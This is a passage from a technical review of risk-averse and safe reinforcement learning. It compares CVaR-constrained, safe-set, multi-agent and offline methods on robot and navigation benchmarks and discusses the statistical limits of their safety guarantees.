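and approaches the usual entropy as q approaches 1. In the earlier example with Q-values 1 and 0 and a temperature of 0.2, soft actor-critic still chose the worse action 0.7% of the time. With q = 1.4, the best policy never chooses it. SafeTAC's actual policy is a mixture of Gaussians, which can make bad actions very unlikely but can't exclude them.

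SafeTAC keeps WCSAC's CVaR constraint, averaged over stored states, but trains the cost critic on multi-step targets. It caps each importance ratio at 1, so the products described earlier can still shrink but cannot exceed 1.

Kim and colleagues trained each method five times on four simulated navigation tasks, then tested it for ten episodes on a real Jackal robot. In the table, TRC is the on-policy predecessor of off-policy TRC, and SafeTAC uses q = 1.2. The simulation columns give the score, then the total violations during training, in thousands. The last column gives the return, violations and number of episodes that ended in a collision.

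| Method | Point | Car | Doggo | Jackal, simulated | Jackal, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTAC | 10.4 / 116 | 18.2 / 61 | 13.6 / 30 | 8.2 / 223 | 21.4 / 20.7 / 0 |
| TRC | 13.0 / 83 | 15.9 / 65 | 11.0 / 45 | 9.2 / 201 | 10.2 / 10.0 / 0 |
| WCSAC | −0.2 / 77 | 5.4 / 33 | 10.5 / 10 | 2.9 / 96 | 1.9 / 0.0 / 0 |
| CPO, mean limit | 8.0 / 267 | 12.5 / 200 | 6.0 / 174 | 6.8 / 523 | 7.4 / 616.1 / 8 |

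WCSAC had the fewest violations during training in every task but the lowest score in three of the four. On the real robot, it caused no violations but achieved less than a tenth of SafeTAC's return. SafeTAC and TRC had almost the same number of violations per unit of return, so SafeTAC's advantage over TRC was mainly higher return rather than safer driving. Ten episodes without a collision are also weak evidence of safety, because the true collision rate could still be as high as 26% per episode at 95% confidence.

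When Kim and colleagues replaced SafeTAC's trust region with an adaptive safety weight κ and kept everything else, the score in the Point task fell from 10.1 to −0.15, while violations during training barely changed. They attribute WCSAC's excessive caution to a weight that grew too large. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the weight in the Gaussian version of WCSAC stayed too small, so an adaptive weight can end up either too large or too small. One-step critic targets also reduced SafeTAC's score, to −0.02, and more than tripled its final violation rate.

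The same laboratory developed both trust-region methods and ran both comparisons. WCSAC's results also vary widely between implementations. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) found a smaller difference. Its method performed about as well as WCSAC in StaticEnv, and had similar costs and higher scores in most environments. The paper attributes the higher scores to double Q-learning and entropy, but WCSAC already uses two reward critics and an entropy bonus, so the cause is unclear.

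### A learned safe set around the actor

WCSAC and the trust-region methods change the policy during training but do not check its individual actions. Günster and colleagues instead correct each action before the robot executes it. Their critic learns the distribution of future violations from each state, and the states whose CVaR is below a threshold form a learned safe set. A controller uses a model of the robot's motion to adjust the actor's command so the robot moves along the boundary of this set instead of crossing it. Soft actor-critic then learns the task with these corrected actions.

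A separate buffer stores unsafe transitions because safe ones would otherwise replace all the examples of failure as the agent becomes safer. The program also loosens the threshold when episode costs are below an allowed budget and tightens it when they are above. This saves tuning, but the CVaR limit is then no longer a fixed standard. The printed CVaR formula multiplies by the variance instead of the standard deviation, which anyone reimplementing the method should correct.

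Günster and colleagues compared the method with WCSAC and others in simulation, with 25 training runs each. In a navigation task with a second moving robot, the method was clearly the best in both safety and return, and only its agents actively steered around the other robot. In robot air hockey, it was safer during training but learned more slowly and finished with a lower return.

The air-hockey test also included a hand-written constraint that accounted only for the next step. With it, the agent did no better than ordinary soft actor-critic in either return or cost. Learning the safe set avoids the need to write such a constraint, but the critic still needs experience of unsafe states in its training data before it can identify them, and the controller needs a reasonably accurate model of the robot.

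### Several agents

When there are several agents, limiting each one's CVaR does not give the same guarantee for the group. If six agents each have a CVaR of at most d at α = 0.1, the chance that at least one agent's cost exceeds d in an episode could be close to 60%. But because CVaR is coherent, the CVaR of their combined cost is at most 6d, so the total exceeds 6d in fewer than 10% of episodes.

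In 2026, Liu and colleagues extended WCSAC to cooperating agents, with a distributional safety critic and an entropy bonus. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) tested this method and three others by tampering with what some of the trained agents observe. In a simulated robotic hand with six agents, targeted disturbances to three of them raised the multi-agent WCSAC's mean cost from 7.2 to as much as 26.3. Random disturbances of the same size left it at about 8.

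The reward did not fall, so an operator who monitored only task performance would have missed the problem. The other three methods also became less safe, and the tail-based critic gave no obvious protection. Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the policies and critics, so this is a stress test rather than an estimate of ordinary sensor faults. They suggest comparing predicted with observed safety costs during operation, so that operators notice a rising cost even when the reward looks normal.

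### What breaks the guarantee

The proof at the start of this section is about the true CVaR of an episode's cost, but most of these methods limit a critic's estimate of it. If the critic's estimate is only 60% of the true value, a limit of 25 allows a true CVaR of up to 41.7, and the probability bound then holds at 41.7 rather than 25.

Engineers can check the chance constraint without the critic by running the finished policy. If 29 independent test episodes all stay within the limit, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of episodes exceed it. To conclude that fewer than 1% do, they would need 299 such episodes. They cannot verify the CVaR itself with any number of episodes unless they also know how large a cost can get.

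These tests apply only to the environment in which the engineers ran them. If the environment changes, a CVaR limit still keeps the mean cost at or below d, as long as the change makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely. But the bound on the probability of exceeding d no longer holds, because at α = 0.1 an event that used to happen in 9% of episodes could now happen in 90%. If the change creates new outcomes, such as a kind of obstacle that never appeared in training, the limit no longer bounds the mean cost either.

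Ying and colleagues derive a more general bound on how far the mean return can shift. The bound is proportional to the change in the transition probabilities and to the gap in value between the best and worst states. At γ = 0.99, a change of 0.01 in total variation distance allows a shift of almost twice that gap, so the bound is too loose to certify a policy for long tasks.

Finally, the limit covers only harm that the cost signal records. If a sensor misses 30% of contacts at random, a recorded cost of 25 corresponds to about 36 real contacts. If the signal counts contacts with marked hazards but not with people, a policy can have a CVaR of zero and still injure someone. Lowering α would not help, because the injuries are missing from every part of the cost distribution. Kim and colleagues' robot had a laser sensor that did not cover every direction, so they dealt with the gap outside the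 learning algorithm by prohibiting the robot from driving backwards.

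## Scarce tail data, exploration and fixed datasets

Every method described so far has to learn from bad outcomes, and a good policy produces few of them. Suppose a program estimates CVaR at α = 0.01 directly from 1,000 episodes. It averages the worst 10 and uses the other 990 only to identify them. If returns are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 0.15 for the CVaR and 0.03 for the mean. The program would need about 21,000 episodes to estimate the CVaR as precisely as the mean from 1,000.

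### Blindness to success

Discarding the good episodes also causes a training failure that Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call "blindness to success". The standard CVaR policy gradient, estimated from N episodes, is

(1/(αN)) Σᵢ 1{Zᵢ ≤ q} (Zᵢ − q) Σₜ ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)

where q is the α-quantile of the N returns. The factor Zᵢ − q is never positive for the episodes that count. The update therefore makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, but it never directly reinforces the actions in successful ones.

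In Greenberg and colleagues' Guarded Maze, reaching the target earns 16 points and each step deducts 1, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard charges a random fee with a mean of 32. This route has the best mean return, while a longer one has the best CVaR at α = 0.05. Each training batch had 400 episodes, and only the 20 with the lowest returns were used to compute the gradient. The agent soon learned to avoid the guard, and at one point it took the long route in up to half of its episodes, but none of those episodes was among the worst 20. After about ten batches, the worst 20 usually all had a return of −32, because the agent had met neither the guard nor the target. Every Zᵢ − q was then zero, so learning stopped.

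The gradient is zero because the objective itself is flat, not because of estimation error. When far more than 5% of episodes return −32, a small change to the policy leaves the worst 5% at −32. Larger batches make this plateau harder to escape, because the sample quantile is less likely to rise above −32 by chance. Greenberg and colleagues show that the chance of escaping within n updates is at most n·exp(−2N(b − α)²), where N is the batch size and b is the fraction of episodes that share the lowest return. For b = 0.25, α = 0.05, N = 400 and a million updates, this bound is about 1 in 80 million.

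Their remedy, CeSoR, starts training at α = 1 and lowers it to the target level over the first 80% of training, so that successful episodes count early on. Used alone, this schedule led the agent to the short route, because by the time the level was low enough to penalise the guard, the agent no longer tried the long route. CeSoR therefore also makes difficult conditions, such as a large penalty from the guard, more common during training, and corrects for this with importance weights. It reached a CVaR of −7 in the maze, compared with −32 for the standard CVaR gradient and −63 for risk-neutral training. Its mean return was 2, slightly below the risk-neutral agent's 4.

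CeSoR requires control over the training conditions, which is possible with a simulator but not with a replay buffer. Its code also keeps the weights between 1/5 and 5 for stability. If CeSoR makes a hazard 20 times as common, the correct weight is 1/20, but the limit raises it to 1/5. The hazard then counts four times as much as it should, and the agent becomes more cautious than α implies.

### Capping returns instead of discarding them

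Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every episode but reduce any return above a cap C to C:

maximise E[min(Z, C)]

Capping the ten returns used earlier at 5, their VaR at α = 0.2, gives −50, 0 and eight 5s, with a mean of −1. The eight good episodes are 6 above this mean, so a policy gradient that measures returns against the mean reinforces their actions. The standard CVaR gradient would use at most the two worst episodes.

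Since min(Z, C) equals C − (C − Z)₊, capping the return Z at C is Bäuerle and Ott's threshold problem with y fixed at C. Mead and colleagues prove that capping yields a CVaR-optimal policy if C is the VaR of the best policy. They also split the capped total into per-step rewards, which without discounting are identical to the redistributed rewards of Muni and colleagues. Muni and colleagues call return capping a heuristic. That description fits how the program chooses C, but not the objective once C is fixed.

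The VaR of the best policy is unknown, so the program gradually moves C towards the VaR of the current policy. This alone could bring back the flat tail, because a cap equal to the lowest return makes all capped returns the same. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum for C, usually just above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

In a harder version of the maze, where the step costs continue for up to 161 steps, all six training runs with return capping found the CVaR-optimal route. Of six runs with a CVaR version of PPO, two found that route, one took the short route and three never learned to reach the target. None of the runs with the standard CVaR gradient reached the target.

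The choice of minimum matters a great deal. In both mazes Mead and colleagues tried, the agent settled on the short route when they set the minimum to the VaR of the best policy, which is the correct cap in theory. They suggest that a lower cap leaves the agent initially indifferent to path length, which gives it time to explore. In a lunar lander task, the do-nothing minimum did not work consistently, so they used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy instead. Training that policy took another 400,000 steps. The method is on-policy, so it uses every new episode but doesn't reuse old ones.

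### What a critic trained on stored data adds

An off-policy critic can learn about the tail of the return distribution from every stored transition, not only from those in the worst episodes. One crash lowers the estimated tail returns at every earlier state that can lead to it, including states from episodes that ended well.

However, replaying data doesn't create new rare events. If 1% of episodes end in a crash, 1,000 episodes contain about 10 crashes. The standard error of the estimated crash probability is almost a third of that probability, no matter how often the program replays the episodes.

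Greenberg and colleagues also tried QR-DQN, the quantile critic described earlier, in their maze. Its CVaR was −73 with the mean objective and −32 when the agent used CVaR both in the critic's targets and to choose actions. The second result was the same as the CVaR policy gradient's. They conclude that blindness to success also affects distributional methods. One maze is limited evidence, and the cause may be different, since this critic also trains on transitions into the maze's target. Perhaps the agent stopped visiting the long route before the critic had learned its value.

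A cautious policy can stop collecting the data it needs to correct its risk estimates. Suppose an action leads to a crash 1% of the time, and the agent sees one crash in its first 20 tries. It estimates the risk at 5%, avoids the action from then on and never corrects the estimate. An agent that sees no crash in 20 tries, which happens 82% of the time, keeps using the action and eventually discovers the risk. Overestimates of danger therefore tend to persist, while the agent corrects underestimates after some crashes. A buffer of limited size can also lose old failures, which is why Günster and colleagues store unsafe transitions separately.

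### Optimistic exploration and conservative safety critics

Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, counter excessive avoidance by making rarely tried actions look better than the data suggest. If F(z) is the learned probability that the return is at most z, their method replaces it with

max{ F(z) − ν/√n(s, a), 0 }

for every z below the highest possible return. Here n(s, a) is how often the agent has tried the action, and ν sets the amount of optimism. The formula moves some probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one. With the ten earlier returns, ν = 0.5 and 25 tries, it moves a probability of 0.1, which removes the −50. CVaR at α = 0.2 then rises from −25 to 2.5, so the agent is more likely to try the action again. After 2,500 tries the estimate would be −22.3, close to the true value.

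Keramati and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and finitely many states and actions, a large enough ν makes the CVaR estimate at least as high as the true value at every α, with high probability. They don't prove this for an agent that is still changing its policy. In continuous state spaces, where exact counts are impossible, they approximate the counts with a density model.

Keramati and colleagues tested the method at α = 0.25 on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent chooses insulin doses after meals. They tuned the settings on one simulated patient and tested them on three others, with ten runs each. Compared with a method that explored by occasionally choosing random actions, optimism reduced the share of training episodes with dangerously high or low blood glucose from 11.2% to 4.2% for one patient, from 2.3% to 1.4% for another and from 3.3% to 1.7% for the third.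 Optimism reduced harm here because the agent learned a good policy sooner. The researchers recommend it for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

Where a single failure is unacceptable, the estimates should err in the other direction. A conservative safety critic estimates the probability G of a later failure and deliberately overestimates it for unfamiliar actions. The estimate follows a Bellman equation,

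G(s, a) = E[f + (1 − f)γG(s′, a′)]

where f is 1 if the step ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The training loss adds a penalty with weight ω:

ω(E[G(s, a)] for recorded actions − E[G(s, a)] for the current policy's actions)

Minimising this penalty raises the estimated probability of failure for actions that the policy favours but the data rarely contain. While exploring, the agent can then reject any action for which this estimate is above a threshold. Unlike a CVaR constraint, this critic does not measure how severe a failure would be.

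Overestimating the risk of failure slows learning. Suppose the overestimate is 0.5/√n after n tries and the threshold is 5%. Even an action that has never failed becomes acceptable only after 100 tries, and the agent can't make those tries while it rejects the action. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a simulator, a human operator or similar states where the critic's risk estimate for the action is already below the threshold.

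### Chance and ignorance in a fixed dataset

When the dataset is fixed, the agent can't try an action to find out what it does. Suppose drivers in a certain situation braked 900 times and swerved 3 times, and swerving causes a crash 10% of the time. There is a 73% chance that none of the three swerves ended in a crash. In that case, a critic trained on this data would rate swerving as safe at every α.

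CVaR doesn't solve this problem, because the spread of a learned return distribution reflects only randomness in the returns. The uncertainty about swerving comes from a lack of knowledge, and a fixed dataset can't reduce it. The actor makes the problem worse by favouring actions whose returns the critic overestimates, and no new data will correct those estimates.

### ORAAC: staying close to recorded actions

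Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced ORAAC, which keeps the policy near the actions in the dataset. A generative network learns to imitate those actions. For each state it proposes an action b, and the actor adjusts it:

a = b + λξ(s, b)

The actor learns the adjustment ξ to increase the CVaR estimated by an implicit quantile critic, and λ limits the size of the adjustment. If b is a steering angle of 0.30, λ is 0.05 and ξ lies between −1 and 1, the final angle b + λξ is between 0.25 and 0.35.

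Allowing only small adjustments to the imitation network's actions prevents large extrapolation errors but also makes the policy depend on the quality of the data. If half the recorded drivers braked and half swerved, the network generates each action about half the time, and a small adjustment can't turn a swerve into braking.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested ORAAC on recorded data from simulated robots, with random penalties for high speed or leaning too far. The "medium" datasets come from partly trained agents and the "expert" ones from fully trained agents. The table gives the CVaR of the return at α = 0.1, with standard deviations in brackets.

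| Dataset | ORAAC | Same design, mean objective | BEAR, mean objective | Recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium | 214 (36) | 66 (34) | 15 (30) | 9 (6) |
| HalfCheetah-expert | 595 (191) | 556 (263) | 44 (20) | 100 (8) |
| Walker2d-medium | 751 (154) | 31 (29) | 517 (66) | −56 (9) |
| Walker2d-expert | 1,172 (71) | 773 (55) | 1,017 (49) | 1,028 (34) |
| Hopper-medium | 1,416 (28) | 1,008 (28) | 1,252 (47) | 674 (5) |
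| Hopper-expert | 980 (28) | 606 (31) | 852 (30) | 827 (12) |

ORAAC has the highest CVaR in every row, but its lead over the mean objective on HalfCheetah-expert is far smaller than the standard deviations. BEAR, an earlier risk-neutral method, had a higher mean return than ORAAC on Walker2d-medium (1,318 against 1,282) and Hopper-medium (1,575 against 1,482). Without the imitation network, ORAAC's CVaR fell to between −55 and 474, so staying near the data mattered more than the choice between mean and CVaR.

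ORAAC applies CVaR separately in each state. Armengol Urpí and colleagues cite Ruszczyński's theorem to justify a policy without memory, but that theorem applies to the nested objective, while their stated goal concerns the whole return.

### CODAC: lowering the estimates for unfamiliar actions

Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, leave the actor free but make the critic pessimistic. (This is not the group behind quantile DSAC, although their method, CODAC, builds on that algorithm.) CODAC adds a penalty to the critic's loss that lowers the estimated quantiles of actions the actor favours and raises those of recorded actions. In the version they analyse, with a squared 2-Wasserstein loss, each update shifts every quantile of an action's return down by

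(ω/2) · (μ(a|s) − π_D(a|s))/π_D(a|s)

where μ is the actor's probability of the action, π_D its frequency in the data and ω the weight of the penalty. With ω = 1, an action with μ = 0.5 and a frequency of 0.1 moves down by 2. One with μ = 0.5 and a frequency of 0.9 moves up by about 0.2. The shift leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged, so the spread still represents chance while the shift represents ignorance.

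Ma and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large positive penalty puts every estimated quantile below the true one, with high probability, so CVaR is also a lower bound. The proof assumes that all actions appear in the data and that returns have a probability density of at least ζ everywhere between their lowest and highest values. This excludes a rare crash separated from ordinary outcomes by a gap. The sampling error that the penalty has to cover is

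(1/ζ)√(5|S| log(4|S||A|/δ)/n)

for |S| states, |A| actions, n records of the action and a failure probability δ for the bound. With 100 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and returns spread over a range of 100, ζ can be at most 0.01. Getting this error down to 10 would take more than 500,000 records for each state and action. The theorem explains why the penalty helps, but it can't certify a policy trained on a realistic dataset.

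In a navigation task with a risky area, Ma and colleagues trained agents on the replay buffer of a risk-neutral agent. CODAC with a CVaR objective never entered the area in 100 test episodes, and its CVaR at α = 0.1 was −14.7. On the same measure, CODAC with a mean objective scored −52.0, ORAAC −64.1 and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which penalises only mean values, −43.4. The CVaR version of CODAC also had the best mean return in this task.

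The results on recorded robot data are less consistent. The "mixed" datasets below are the replay buffers of the medium agents, and the entries are again CVaR at α = 0.1, averaged over five training runs.

| Dataset | CODAC, CVaR | CODAC, mean | ORAAC | CQL, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium | −27 | −41 | 91 | −15 |
| HalfCheetah-mixed | 239 | 149 | 119 | 12 |
| Hopper-medium | 976 | 953 | 768 | 693 |
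| Hopper-mixed | 1,450 | 1,458 | 525 | −21 |
| Walker2d-medium | 902 | 1,159 | 663 | 1,344 |
| Walker2d-mixed | 261 | 106 | −70 | −64 |

A risk-neutral method had the best tail performance on Walker2d-medium by a wide margin, and the two versions of CODAC were nearly equal on both Hopper datasets. Ma and colleagues suggest that mean and CVaR are strongly correlated in these tasks, and that CVaR estimates vary more and can make training unstable. ORAAC did much worse on the mixed data for Hopper and Walker2d than on the medium data, as expected of a method that imitates old policies. Its scores on the medium datasets are lower than those in its own paper, so implementation details matter.

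Ma and colleagues chose the penalty weight by running policies in the simulator. The results depend on this weight, but someone with only a dataset couldn't test it that way and would have to guess.

Penalising the whole return distribution has no evident advantage when only the mean matters. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained a scheduling agent offline to minimise total completion time, and replaced its penalty on mean values with CODAC's distributional penalty. Even at the best setting, the average performance gap increased by 1.59%, and the strongest penalty made training unstable. The paper leaves open whether a risk-sensitive objective would change the result.

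### Learned models and whole-episode objectives

According to Moghimi and Ku, Rigter and colleagues (2023) learn a model of the environment from the dataset, then train an actor and critic on a nested risk objective. The model can generate the many next states that nested CVaR needs for each state and action, whereas a stored transition contains only one.

An agent can also use learned models to include uncertainty from missing data in its risk measure. Suppose a program fits five models to the same data, and for an unfamiliar action four predict a next state worth 10 while one predicts a next state worth 0. If the program pools their predictions, CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0, so the agent avoids the action without a separate penalty. For a familiar action, the models would agree. However, a single α then controls caution towards both chance and missing data, although an operator may want different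 amounts of each. Moghimi and Ku also object that learning models takes a lot of computation, and that small model errors can compound over many steps.

Moghimi and Ku's own offline methods, OAC-SRM (with a stochastic policy) and TD3BC-SRM (with a deterministic one), optimise a spectral risk measure of the whole-episode return. TD3BC-SRM builds on TD3BC, which penalises the actor for departing from the recorded actions. The whole-episode score described earlier replaces the mean, so the risk level can vary with past rewards, unlike in ORAAC or CODAC. Moghimi and Ku know of no earlier work on whole-episode risk measures in the offline setting, and report that their methods outperformed other risk-sensitive offline algorithms across various environments.

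### Estimating a policy's tail from logged data

Before deploying a policy, an operator may want to estimate its CVaR from old records. The direct approach gives each logged episode a weight wᵢ, the product of the importance ratios of all its actions, and estimates the distribution of returns as

F(z) = Σ wᵢ 1{Zᵢ ≤ z} / Σ wᵢ

CVaR can be computed from this weighted distribution without a critic, but the products of the ratios soon become extreme. If each ratio is 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability, 1,000 episodes of ten steps carry about as much information as 7 episodes from the new policy. At α = 0.1, fewer than one of those 7 would fall in the tail on average. With 20 steps per episode, all 1,000 episodes together carry less information than one episode from the new policy.

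Reweighting also can't account for outcomes missing from the data. In the driving example, evaluating a new policy that always swerves would give each of the three recorded swerves a weight of about 301 and the other 900 records a weight of zero. If none of the three swerves ended in a crash, the estimated CVaR would not reflect any risk of a crash.

Fitted distributional evaluation avoids the products by training a distributional critic on one-step targets. But it relies on the critic's estimates for actions poorly represented in the data, and these can be badly wrong. Ma and colleagues compared critics' predictions with returns from simulated episodes starting in ten states. On Walker2d-mixed, ORAAC's critic predicted a mean return of 770,000 when the true value was about 118.

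CODAC's penalty kept its CVaR predictions below the simulated values, but not always close to them. On Walker2d-mixed, it predicted 60 when the simulated CVaR was 86. On combined medium and expert data, it predicted −128 when the simulated CVaR was 265. An operator who required a positive CVaR would have rejected that policy, although even its worst tenth of episodes averaged a good return.
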